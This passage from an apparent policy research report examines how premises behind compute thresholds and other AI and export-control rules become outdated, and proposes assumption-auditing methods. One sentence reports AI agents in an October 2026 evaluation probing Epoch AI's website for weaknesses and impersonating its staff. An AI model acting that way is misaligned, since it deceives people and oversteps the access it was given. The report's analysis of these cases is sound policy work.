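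Very large spending therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for leading. This supports concentrating oversight of new abilities on a few companies. But the five companies in the table used only about 6.1 million H100-equivalents of AI computing, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation. The rest ran other language models, recommendation systems, image generators and much else.

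OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that share may rise quickly. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have more than 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production.

### Abilities that surprise, resist control and spread

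Anderljung and colleagues based their 2023 case for regulation on three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release; developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely available model; and abilities spread quickly to people whom regulators cannot reach.

They wrote that a model's average performance improved smoothly with compute, while particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, sometimes improved suddenly. They acknowledged that other researchers disputed this evidence. Later events fit the distinction fairly well. Hacking ability had been rising on a measurable trend before the jumps of April 2026, and the falling loss of OpenAI's models did not predict when they would start producing new mathematics.

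Controlling access has been as hard as expected, judging by the fraudulent accounts used in the distillation campaigns and DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak refusals. Even safety tests can go wrong. During another company's evaluation in October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

Evidence that AI capabilities spread rapidly was already strong in 2023. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, users posted them publicly within a week. Stanford researchers then used answers from an OpenAI model to turn LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Since then, the measured lag between closed and open-weight models has mostly been under a year, so the evidence supports a stronger claim than the original premise.

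None of this shows that the abilities have caused harm on the scale Anderljung and colleagues feared. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Claude Fable 5 came out. This is useful evidence against an immediate wave of attacks on ordinary people, but it covers only a few months, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

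### Two effects of greater efficiency

Pilz and colleagues divided the gains from better chips and algorithms into an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets every developer get more from the same budget.

In an invented example, a leading company spends $1 billion on training, a follower spends $100 million and a small lab spends $10 million. Each tenfold increase in effective spending adds 10 points to a model's score, and efficiency rises tenfold every two years. A dangerous ability appears at a score of 40 points.

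| Year | Leader | Follower | Small laboratory | Cost of reaching 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 | $10 billion |
| 2 | **40** | 30 | 20 | $1 billion |
| 4 | 50 | **40** | 30 | $100 million |
| 6 | 60 | 50 | **40** | $10 million |

Everyone eventually gets the dangerous ability, yet the leader stays 10 points ahead of the follower throughout. The example also gives a formula for how long a follower needs:

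lag in years = log(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Here the leader spends ten times as much and efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year, so the lag is two years. If the leader also raised its spending tenfold every two years, it would reach 40 points after one year and be 30 points ahead by year four.

This pattern has held, with followers reproducing abilities within months and leaders continuing to find new ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a similar pattern in the use of models, in which a chip shortage raises the price of the best models while small, cheap ones soon match today's frontier.

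The timing fits much less well. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. The formula gives a lag of 3.2 years if we substitute compute for spending and use Amodei's estimate of a fourfold yearly gain in algorithms, but the actual lag was six and a half months. One pair of models is weak evidence, and Epoch AI has low confidence in its compute figure for Grok 4, but an error in that figure is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

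The simple version of the model assumes that all developers train alone, have the same methods and can use only their own models. Pilz and colleagues discussed what happens without those assumptions. Secret methods and faster-growing budgets help leaders, while published weights and stolen models help followers. Distillation also helps followers, though their list of exceptions did not emphasize it. On balance, these exceptions seem to have helped followers more, at least as measured by how long they take to catch up.

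A performance ceiling would remove the leader's advantage. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending barely improves them and everyone else can catch up. The same may be true of some dangerous tasks, because an attacker gains little from a better model once an existing one can carry out a particular attack reliably. Leaders can still use stronger models, or more copies of them, to find and fix weaknesses first. Pilz and colleagues warned that this may not work in areas such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

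### Why these premises lasted

All four premises describe physical supply, relative position or the direction of change, and none depends on a particular number or training method. By contrast, Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute relied on a training method in which fine-tuning took around 1% as much compute, and reinforcement learning changed that within about a year.

Figures from the papers that stated the successful premises offer a better comparison, because the same people wrote both at the same time.

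| Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|
| AI supercomputers draw up to dozens of megawatts (Sastry and colleagues) | 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 in September 2026 |
| Others commonly match a new result within 1–2 years (Anderljung and colleagues) | 3 to 10 months for open-weight models, on most estimates |
| The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars (Anderljung and colleagues) | About $400 million for GPT-4.5's final training run |
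| Large investors double their spending on training every two years (Pilz and colleagues) | OpenAI planned to triple its total compute spending in 2026 |

The supercomputer controls of the 1990s count against this explanation. They also relied on a premise about physical supply that failed within a decade, once customers could build fast machines from ordinary parts.

The military applications of the 1990s needed a roughly fixed amount of computing, which ordinary products soon provided. The AI frontier, by contrast, has kept moving. The largest AI data centres have grown slightly faster than the supply of new chips, so a leading project is still enormous compared with everyone else's. But any fixed level of AI ability becomes easier to reach with less hardware, much as those military applications came within reach of ordinary products. A site with a few thousand chips can now match an ability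 that recently needed a giant data centre. The premise about hardware therefore holds up for identifying the leading projects, but not for containing any particular ability.

Relative claims can also fail. Open models matched the best closed ones for a while in 2024, partly because one company, Meta, decided to publish its models' weights.

Some numerical forecasts have held up. In 1996, Blaze and colleagues forecast how easily cheap chips could break a 56-bit key, and ten years later their forecast was off by less than one bit. Stewart reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. Both forecasts included a rate of growth. A number seems most likely to go out of date when it describes a fixed level in a field where everything is growing.

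This explanation needs some caution because it comes from premises chosen because they survived, and vague claims survive easily. Dangerous abilities "can" appear unexpectedly even if 99 out of 100 arrive exactly when researchers predicted. The other three premises were easier to disprove. A frontier model trained on scattered home computers would have counted against the premise about hardware, a small company with the world's best model against the one about spending, and followers who caught up permanently against the two-effect model.

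A vague premise also supports fewer conclusions. The fact that abilities spread is a good reason to prepare for them, but a government planning its defences has to know whether they will take four months or two years to spread.

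## How the cases compare, and what they imply for rule design

Most of the premises that failed did so within three years of their first use in a rule or policy argument. The table compares the eight cases and gives the number of years from a rule's adoption, or from an argument's publication where no rule existed, to the first public event that showed the premise failing. "Too many" means a rule covered harmless things, and "too few" means it missed things its drafters wanted to cover.

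The warning about supercomputers comes from the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), in which a panel on computer technology wrote that fixed speed limits were already obsolete. The American and Japanese governments adopted such a limit that same year. Warnings earlier than those in the table may exist, particularly for encryption.

| Premise | Kind of failure | Years to visible failure | First public warning | Error | Response |
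|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militarily useful computers are fast and rare | Drift, then a failing proxy | 2 (workstations); 8 (clusters) | 1991, expert panel | Too many, then too few | Officials raised the limit repeatedly and changed the unit in 2006 |
| Only intelligence agencies can break 40-bit keys | Drift | 3 | 1995, the broken key itself | Too many | Officials allowed 56 bits, then dropped the limit for most buyers |
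| A fixed amount of training compute marks the most capable models | Drift, with a weakening proxy | 1.5 | July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues | Both | EU review, with no new number by December 2026 |
| Compute spent before release determines performance | Failing proxy | 1 | December 2023, Davidson and colleagues | Too few | EU code covers inference in risk assessments; thresholds unchanged |
| Larger pre-training runs no longer pay off | Drift (the trend reversed) | Under 2 | February 2025, critics at the time | No rule used it | Researchers revised their view |
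| Training cost keeps most developers out | Drift, and an unclear category (whose compute counts) | 1.5 | 2023, Pilz and colleagues | Too few | US agencies advised companies to watch for distillation |
| Open-weight models stay well behind | Drift | 1 | 2023, survey of open models | Too few | A US export rule allowed for it, but officials dropped the rule |
| One test before release is enough | Outdated category | 2 | July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues | Too few | Companies and the EU code added triggers for retesting |

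The six AI cases involve many of the same laws and papers, so they provide much less evidence than six independent cases would.

### Warnings, numbers and measures

In every case except encryption, someone had published a warning before the failure became visible. Lawmakers took some account of these warnings. President Biden's executive order required the Commerce Department to update its threshold regularly, and the AI Act requires the Commission to do the same. But the order lasted only 15 months, and the Commission has not yet changed the Act's threshold.

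Hindsight also makes people who give warnings look better than they should. The claim that pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains was a warning to regulators too, but any regulator who stopped monitoring large training runs because of it would have regretted this within two years.

Officials seem to respond faster when a limit is too strict than when it is easy to evade. When the MTOPS limit covered too many computers, manufacturers lost sales and complained, and officials raised the limit. When buyers got around it with clusters, no American company had a reason to object. The President's reports to Congress in 2000 discussed clusters but left out that some already exceeded the new limits. GAO thought including this fact would have shown that the controls were ineffective.

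In five of the six AI cases, a rule or argument leaves something out. Companies sometimes ask for wider coverage, as Anthropic did when it campaigned for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, but they usually have more reason to ask for narrower coverage.

Changing a limit was easier than changing the unit it was expressed in, though the evidence comes mostly from supercomputers. The licence limit rose five times in six years, while its unit, MTOPS, lasted for 15 years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced MTOPS, gives one reason for the delay. People had suggested alternatives since 1999, but each either was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

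Even changing a number can go wrong if it appears in several places. The Bureau admitted that officials had raised the main limit several times but repeatedly overlooked a related figure of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in the regulations. It also converted an old anti-terrorism limit of 6 MTOPS into the new unit without raising it, so a regulation published in 2006 still used the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s processor, as a cut-off.

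A correction can go out of date just as the assumption it replaced did. The Clinton administration allowed conditional exports of 56-bit encryption in late 1996, and volunteers broke a 56-bit key in June 1997. The 2006 formula multiplied the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3, which the Bureau called a rough approximation, based on how the two types then compared. The Wassenaar countries set a related limit on software according to what chipmakers expected to be producing by the end of 2007.

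### Where the cases differ

Anyone who knew a key's length, an attacker's budget and the speed of chips could estimate when the key would become too short, as Blaze and colleagues did in 1996. Nobody could have calculated when o1 would arrive this way. Researchers knew by 2023 that choosing among many answers improved a model's results, but they didn't know when reinforcement learning would produce a model that used extra computation so well. So Congress could have given the 40-bit limit an expiry date, but for rules based on training compute, a legislature can only give someone the power to respond when the technology changes.

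MTOPS also differed from training compute in that it measured a product for sale rather than a process inside a company. Anyone with a computer's specifications could calculate its MTOPS score, and officials could see how widely it sold. The 1991 panel proposed treating a computer as too common to control if it met six of eight conditions, such as total production of at least a million units, a price below $25,000 and a volume under one cubic metre.

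A training run has no sales figures, and its total compute depends on what the developer counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy, where it is unclear whether the repeated computation should count twice. They also imagine a developer using a model above the compute threshold to discover a more efficient design, then using that design to train a new model below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that excluding repeated computation and abandoned branches would let developers hide substantial parts of their work from regulators.

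### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a general version of this difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains it as a tension between knowledge and control. Early on, governments can still change a technology's course, but nobody knows enough about the harm it might do. Later the harm is clear, but people have built the technology into products and businesses. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes a passage that describes control at this later stage as "costly and slow", but argues that the dilemma is not a true one.

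The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than law. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) discusses it alongside the Collingridge dilemma and attributes part of the gap to governments becoming less able to adapt.

The eight cases fit the pacing problem better than Collingridge's dilemma. In his dilemma, regulators lack knowledge at the start, but in these cases researchers often knew about a rule's weakness when officials adopted it, or soon afterwards. The rule itself became hard to change. Congress had written the computer controls into a statute, and McLoughlin and Fergusson report that an attempt to repeal them failed in the House in May 2003, by 217 votes to 207. Collingridge's point still applies to the wider effects of AI on society, which nobody can yet predict well.

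### A fixed number with a review duty

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that current rules for frontier AI mostly require the same things of developers, such as published safety plans and risk assessments, but differ in what they govern. Four designs are worth comparing by the technical assumptions each still depends on.

A fixed number with a duty to review it works only if the measure is sound and somebody updates the number in time. In the United States, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, answer public comments and wait at least 30 days before a new rule takes effect. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024), this process takes from several months to several years, and White House review of a major rule typically adds several months. Congress can shorten these steps, and agencies can sometimes skip them. In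 October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the waiting period for a rule on AI chip exports.

The design also assumes that the reviewer has the power to change the part that fails. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows how hard this is to arrange. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second condition would have covered more models as algorithms improved.

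The final version replaced that condition with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded more models as chips got cheaper. Starting in 2027, an agency could have changed the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the cost figure. Within a few months, the drafters' concern had shifted from covering too few models to covering too many.

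Courts may limit the reviewer further. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. An agency whose explicit authority covers only the compute figure may therefore be unable to switch to another measure.

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse unless someone acts to keep it. The National Academies panel suggested that controls on a computer product should lapse after a set period unless an agency objected. The period would be two years for products costing $4,000 or less and ten years for those costing $1 million or more. This suits computers, which become less sensitive as they age. A sunset clause would also suit an AI rule that covers too many old models, but it would make matters worse if the rule already missed dangerous models.

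### A number tied to the frontier

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

The second count is stable because of how developers divide their compute. In the data Kumar and Manning used, models ten times larger receive about ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold range of sizes contains a similar number of models. This gives a rough formula:

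models covered per year ≈ 2.3 ÷ (largest run's share of the year's training compute)

Here 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, and the share is the largest run's fraction of the compute used to train all the models released that year. The middle of Kumar and Manning's range for this share is about 16%, which means the rule would cover about 15 models. The result depends on how concentrated compute is, not on the total. If the largest run took 50% of the compute, the rule would cover about five models, and if it took 5%, about 46.

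A threshold tied to the frontier therefore assumes that the industry will stay about as concentrated as it is now, that regulators know the size of the largest run, and that the most dangerous models are among the largest. The last assumption looks doubtful if Anthropic is right that some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of those models may even be below 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is one-tenth of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

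### Duties on the developer

In their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

One proposal compares AI companies to banks and would regulate the company as a whole. A drug maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it ships, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Company-wide rules can cover stolen algorithms, sabotage by employees and AI systems used only internally. They also avoid the question of when a modified model counts as new. Developers would regularly report any major new capabilities they had found, and would separately disclose big decisions made between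 reports.

This design assumes that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and that the worst risks will keep coming from the biggest spenders. The first assumption is fairly safe. The dollar figure would still go out of date, because developers' budgets are growing quickly. But this growth means a fixed figure covers more companies over time, and those companies will complain if it covers too many.

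The assumption about risk is weaker. Judging by their published accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai probably both spent well under $1 billion in 2025, even with salaries included. Yet a year later Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only months behind the frontier in hacking. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer. They would still apply their approach to the leading developers, and would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

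A developer might also try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and because so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

A law has to specify what companies must do as well as which companies it covers. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments. A law that only requires companies to write such commitments would not solve that problem. Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, though critics worry that the industry would capture it.

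### Tests of capability

A rule could instead apply to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing. Such a rule doesn't depend on compute tracking capability, but it assumes that testers can find the ability and that developers want them to. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a bad result brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. Tests also need a finished model, so such a rule can hardly govern the training itself, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

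The test also needs a fixed setup, because a model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. It needs a fixed, published standard too, because companies otherwise cannot know what they have to pass. ARI (2026) describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

The Institute for Law & AI describes a related option, a definition based on what regulators do not yet understand. Similarly, under US law on toxic chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances and treats any others as new. Under such a definition, an AI model would leave the regulated category once officials were familiar with its capabilities and risks. The category would keep up with the frontier without anyone updating a numerical threshold. But officials would have to judge when they understood a model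 well enough, and they could be wrong if a new scaffold later gave it capabilities they hadn't expected.

### The case against constant revision

Frequent updates make any of these rules harder to follow. A company that cannot tell whether a rule covers it may spend money on unnecessary compliance or break the law by accident. A developer planning a long training run needs to know which duties will apply when the run ends. Public comment slows rulemaking, but it can improve a rule and make officials more accountable.

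Each revision is also a chance to lobby. The computer industry supplied the forecasts behind several MTOPS increases, and France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold. Annual reviews would give companies and governments that chance every year, while the people an overlooked model might harm have no trade association to lobby for them.

A crude threshold may work well enough for years as a first filter if crossing it brings only light duties. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could handle the growing number of models above a threshold by expanding their regulatory staff and reducing the duties on less risky models, without changing the threshold. This is a good argument for tolerating a rule that covers too much, but a poor one for tolerating a rule that misses dangerous models, because more of them will fall below the threshold every year as algorithms improve.

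For drift, a published formula can make a rule adaptable and predictable, since companies can calculate next year's number themselves. But the formula also depends on a technical assumption. Suppose the United States had added one bit to its 40-bit encryption limit every 18 months from 1992, following the usual rule that computing power doubles in that time. The limit would have reached about 44 bits by January 1999, the month EFF and its volunteers broke a 56-bit key in less than a day. The formula would have accounted for faster chips but not for people pooling their computers over the internet.

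## Methods for finding outdated premises

In 1995 Goodman and colleagues listed the three premises behind the supercomputer controls, tested each one and advised the government to check them again every year. In most policy papers, the premises are scattered through the text or unstated. Military planners and intelligence analysts have routines for finding such premises, and AI governance researchers can use these routines with few changes.

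### Assumption-Based Planning

The research institute RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Army planners had been projecting current trends into a single most likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, thought this reasonable in a stable period such as the Cold War but risky when no single future is very likely. Their method starts with an existing plan and has five steps:

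1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is a claim about the future that the plan depends on. It is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. Decide how far ahead the plan has to work, list plausible changes within that period, and see which assumptions those changes would make false.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
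4. Define shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true or, if its failure would be welcome, to bring that failure about.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which summarizes a later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. In the book, Dewar focuses on "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions", meaning those that matter and could fail.

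A researcher can test whether a conclusion depends on a premise by supposing that the premise is false and checking whether the conclusion still holds. By this test, the case for a compute threshold depends on the claim that training compute predicts capability, but not on the exact cost of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because only a few companies would attempt one even if it cost $50 million instead of $100 million.

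Whether a premise is likely to go out of date depends on how long the policy has to last. Many premises about AI seem likely to hold for six months, but few seem likely to hold for 15 years, which is how long US export controls used MTOPS to measure computer performance.

Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and that others must not be able to fake it to mislead the planner. A developer's announcement of its own benchmark score is a poor signpost on both counts, because the developer chooses the test and the setup.

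US agencies' advice to companies on spotting distillation is a shaping action, since it is meant to keep followers' costs high. The European Commission's power to designate individual models below the compute threshold is a hedge, because it gives the Commission another way to act if compute stops being a reliable sign of dangerous models.

Dewar and colleagues suggest finding hedging actions by imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and planning for it. A legislator might imagine that in 2029 the most dangerous model took only 10²⁴ FLOP to train, then ask which parts of a draft law would still apply to it. If none would, the draft needs a second way to cover such a model.

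Once the first two steps are complete, the last three can follow in any order. The method works best on mature plans, because a tentative plan involves few hard choices and so reveals few assumptions. A draft bill will therefore reveal more assumptions than a paper that lists options.

### The key assumptions check and the evidence for such techniques

Intelligence analysts use a quicker procedure called the key assumptions check. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) defines it as a systematic effort to make explicit and question the assumptions that guide an analyst's interpretation of evidence. The analyst writes down a conclusion, lists everything that must be true for it to hold, and asks why each item should be true and what would make it false. This takes an afternoon and suits a paper that is nearly finished.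 Assumption-Based Planning takes longer but also produces a list of things to monitor and actions to take.

American intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques like this one much more widely after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends them for dealing with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. But in 2014, Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods and found that none of their agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis.

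The few experiments they found had mixed results:

- In a study published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two controlled experiments and had little effect in the other.
- In a 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation, comparing evidence against several competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence.
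- The psychologist Philip Tetlock described two experiments in 2005 in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders of the technique reply that agencies use scenarios to show policymakers a range of futures, and do not use them to make predictions.
- Academic studies of devil's advocacy found that it does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes increases their confidence in the view they already held.

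None of these studies tested the key assumptions check on its own. In a pilot study, Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of intelligence publications and found that the minority using structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes. This is weak evidence that the techniques help, because more thorough analysts may be more likely to use them. Many analysts also told the researchers the techniques took too much time.

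Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They call theirs a success because Army planners found it useful, which is a much lower standard than showing that it improved their plans.

There is thus little evidence that these techniques make anyone's judgment more accurate. The better reason to use them is the record they leave. If a paper lists its premises with dates, another researcher can find the outdated one in minutes, even if the author never looks at the paper again. But a good list is not enough, as in the supercomputer case, where the administration set one of its limits below the lowest speed that Goodman and colleagues thought anyone could control.

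### A worked entry for training compute

A useful entry states its premise precisely enough that evidence could disprove it. This entry covers the premise that training compute tracks capability, as a careful researcher might have written it in 2023.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | When two general-purpose models come out within a year of each other, and one took at least ten times as much training compute, that one is clearly more capable |
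| Date | July 2023 |
| Source | Anderljung and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation* |
| Number in the source | 10²⁶ FLOP, given as an example of a threshold |
| Meaning of "capable" | Average performance across many benchmarks |
| What depends on it | Legal duties that apply only above a compute threshold |
| Review | January 2024, then every six months, and whenever a signpost fires |

Anderljung and colleagues did not state the premise this way, so the researcher has to supply the factor of ten. The factor should be too large for ordinary drift and measurement error to explain an exception. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about four each year, and estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two. Together these could explain an eightfold difference over a year, so ten is a reasonable round number.

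The next table gives four signposts and the dates when the public record would have triggered them.

| Signpost | Fired | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation per answer adds at least 10 percentage points to a leading model's score on a hard exam | September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 |
| Post-training takes more than 10% as much compute as pre-training in a model near the frontier | January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 |
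| A model matches or beats another that came out up to a year earlier and used at least ten times as much compute | January 2025 (borderline); January 2026 (clear) | DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B; Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 |
| A developer discloses that a record-setting model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP | December 2026 | Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models |

Ord reads OpenAI's graph as showing that o1 gained about 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The graph's compute axis had no numbers at first, so a researcher in September 2024 could have recorded only that the signpost had probably been reached.

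Epoch AI published an analysis of R1's training 11 days after the model's release. The figure of about 20% was twice the level in the signpost. Epoch AI could answer so quickly only because DeepSeek had published its methods. Erben and colleagues note that no other developer of a reasoning model had shared details of its training or how it divided its compute.

R1 was also close to the threshold for the signpost about matching a model with ten times the compute. It scored about 140 on the ECI, roughly 10 points above Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released six months earlier and trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One published estimate of R1's training compute is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes the ratio 10.9 and triggers the signpost. Adding separate estimates for its pre-training and reinforcement learning gives 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a ratio of 9.7, which does not trigger it.

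A year later, the ratio of Grok 4's compute to Kimi K2.5's was much more clearly above ten. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain, but it would have to be more than eight times too high for the true ratio to be below ten.

The signpost about record-setting models appeared last because it depended on a company's decision to publish. Anthropic had released the models earlier in 2026, so the premise had failed in this respect months before outsiders could know.

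When a signpost shows that a premise has become more vulnerable, the right response is to review the premise, which may need only narrower wording. By February 2025, a researcher could have replaced the premise behind compute thresholds with the weaker claim that large training runs are a good place to look for new abilities, but a model below the threshold may be just as capable as one above it. This claim still supports using compute as a first filter, but not a law that exempts models below the threshold. The EU's duties for models above its threshold started to apply in August 2025.

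### The risk of hindsight

Good signposts are easy to choose in hindsight, so one check is whether anyone could have thought of them at the time. A researcher could have drawn the signposts about longer answers and post-training from Davidson and colleagues' December 2023 review, which covered ways of choosing among several answers and gains from fine-tuning. The signpost about record-setting models could have come from Anderljung and colleagues' warning that 10²⁶ FLOP would capture less of the danger as algorithms improved. However, Epoch AI had not yet built the ECI, so a researcher in 2023 would have had to average several benchmarks, perhaps with different results.

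The exact numbers in a signpost also affect whether and when it is triggered. If the comparison signpost had used a factor of five instead of ten, Llama 3 8B's win over Falcon 180B would have triggered it in April 2024, while at a factor of 100 even Kimi K2.5 would not have triggered it. If the signpost on computation per answer had accepted any 10-point gain, it would have been triggered before anyone wrote the entry, because voting among repeated answers had already raised the score of Google's Minerva by almost 17 points in 2022.

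A fair list would also include signposts that seemed sensible but would have misled people. "Leading companies report disappointing results from larger training runs" would have been triggered by early 2025, shortly before pre-training started improving quickly again. "Someone trains a model close to the frontier for under $10 million" would have been triggered when DeepSeek published its $5.6 million figure, which left out the cost of the research behind the model.

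Researchers can avoid this problem only by publishing signposts before they know the outcome. For example, a researcher who relies on the premise that open-weight models trail the frontier by three to ten months could announce now that they will review it if two consecutive estimates, made with the same method, fall outside that range.

### Auditing a paper or a law

A researcher auditing someone else's text marks every technical claim that the conclusion needs, then traces each citation back to the original measurement or estimate. The researcher then checks the date of the data rather than the publication date. For instance, *Algorithmic progress in language models* came out in 2024 but used models from 2012 to 2023, so a paper that cites it in 2026 relies on data at least three years old.

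The original may also measure something different from what the later text needs. DeepSeek's cost figure, for example, covered only the final training run. Later texts also often omit the original's conditions. Erben and colleagues write that training compute indicates a model's capabilities "under the current training paradigm". An auditor should look for phrases like this in the original and check whether the condition still holds.

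The researcher then reruns the argument with the current value and finds how far the value would have to change for the conclusion to fail. The template below is filled in for Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical claim | Fine-tuning takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training |
| Original source and date | Heim and Koessler's estimate, 2024 |
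| Conditions | Fine-tuning as developers did it before reasoning models |
| Conclusion that needs the claim | A regulator can count pre-training alone |
| Current values | About 20% for DeepSeek-R1, roughly 100% for Grok 4, over 100% for Composer 1.5 |
| Argument rerun | The regulator misses 1% of training compute at the old value, 17% for R1 and half for Grok 4 |
| Value at which the conclusion fails | 100%, where the count is half the true total |
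| Verdict | Tolerable for R1, but not for Grok 4 or Composer 1.5 |
| What needs to change | The definition of what to count |
| Next check | In six months, or when a developer discloses a new figure |

The 100% limit reflects a judgment that an error is tolerable if it is smaller than the twofold difference between methods of estimating compute. A stricter auditor could object that estimation errors go in both directions, while leaving out post-training always makes the total too low and gives developers a reason to move compute there. With a limit of 10%, the conclusion would have failed with R1.

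Laws are harder to audit because their numbers rarely come with citations. Even Erben and colleagues, who were advising the EU on its threshold, wrote only that legislators had "likely" set it to capture models as capable as the most advanced at the time. An auditor may have to compare drafts, read hearing records, or ask the people who negotiated the text.

Definitions can contain premises too. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, describes training compute as covering activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". Those words fit the premise that a model's capabilities are mostly settled before it is deployed. The auditor should also search the rest of the law for the same number or term, since American officials repeatedly missed an old MTOPS figure elsewhere in their regulations. The audit should also record who has the power to change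 each number and definition.

### Sources for keeping current

An audit needs current values, and every source of them leaves something out.

| Source | What it measures | How often | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data | Training compute, general capability, prices, chips and the lag of open models | Continuously, though particular estimates may be months apart | Unreleased models; compute that developers do not disclose |
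| METR's evaluations | What models can do, and how much AI speeds up research inside a company | Irregularly | Depends on companies for access and permission to publish |
| System cards | A developer's own tests of one model | With each major release | The developer chooses the tests, and later scaffolds can change the results |
| International AI Safety Report | The published evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards | Yearly, with two updates in 2025 | Slow; limited mostly to public research |
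| EU AI Office's stocktaking | Capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research | At meetings of EU advisory bodies | Outsiders may learn only which topics it covered |
| Forecasts | What people expect, ideally with dates and probabilities | Varies | Vague questions; shared mistakes |
| Direct use | How a product performs on the researcher's own tasks | Any day | A few tasks, public models and an ordinary budget |

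A frequently updated source can still be too slow for a particular question. Epoch AI published estimates of the general lag between open and closed models on 30 October 2025 and 29 May 2026, seven months apart. Both estimates put the lag at about four months or less, so an open model could have caught up with a new closed one before the next estimate appeared. Other results provide some evidence between general estimates, but they can be much narrower. In September 2026, for example, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

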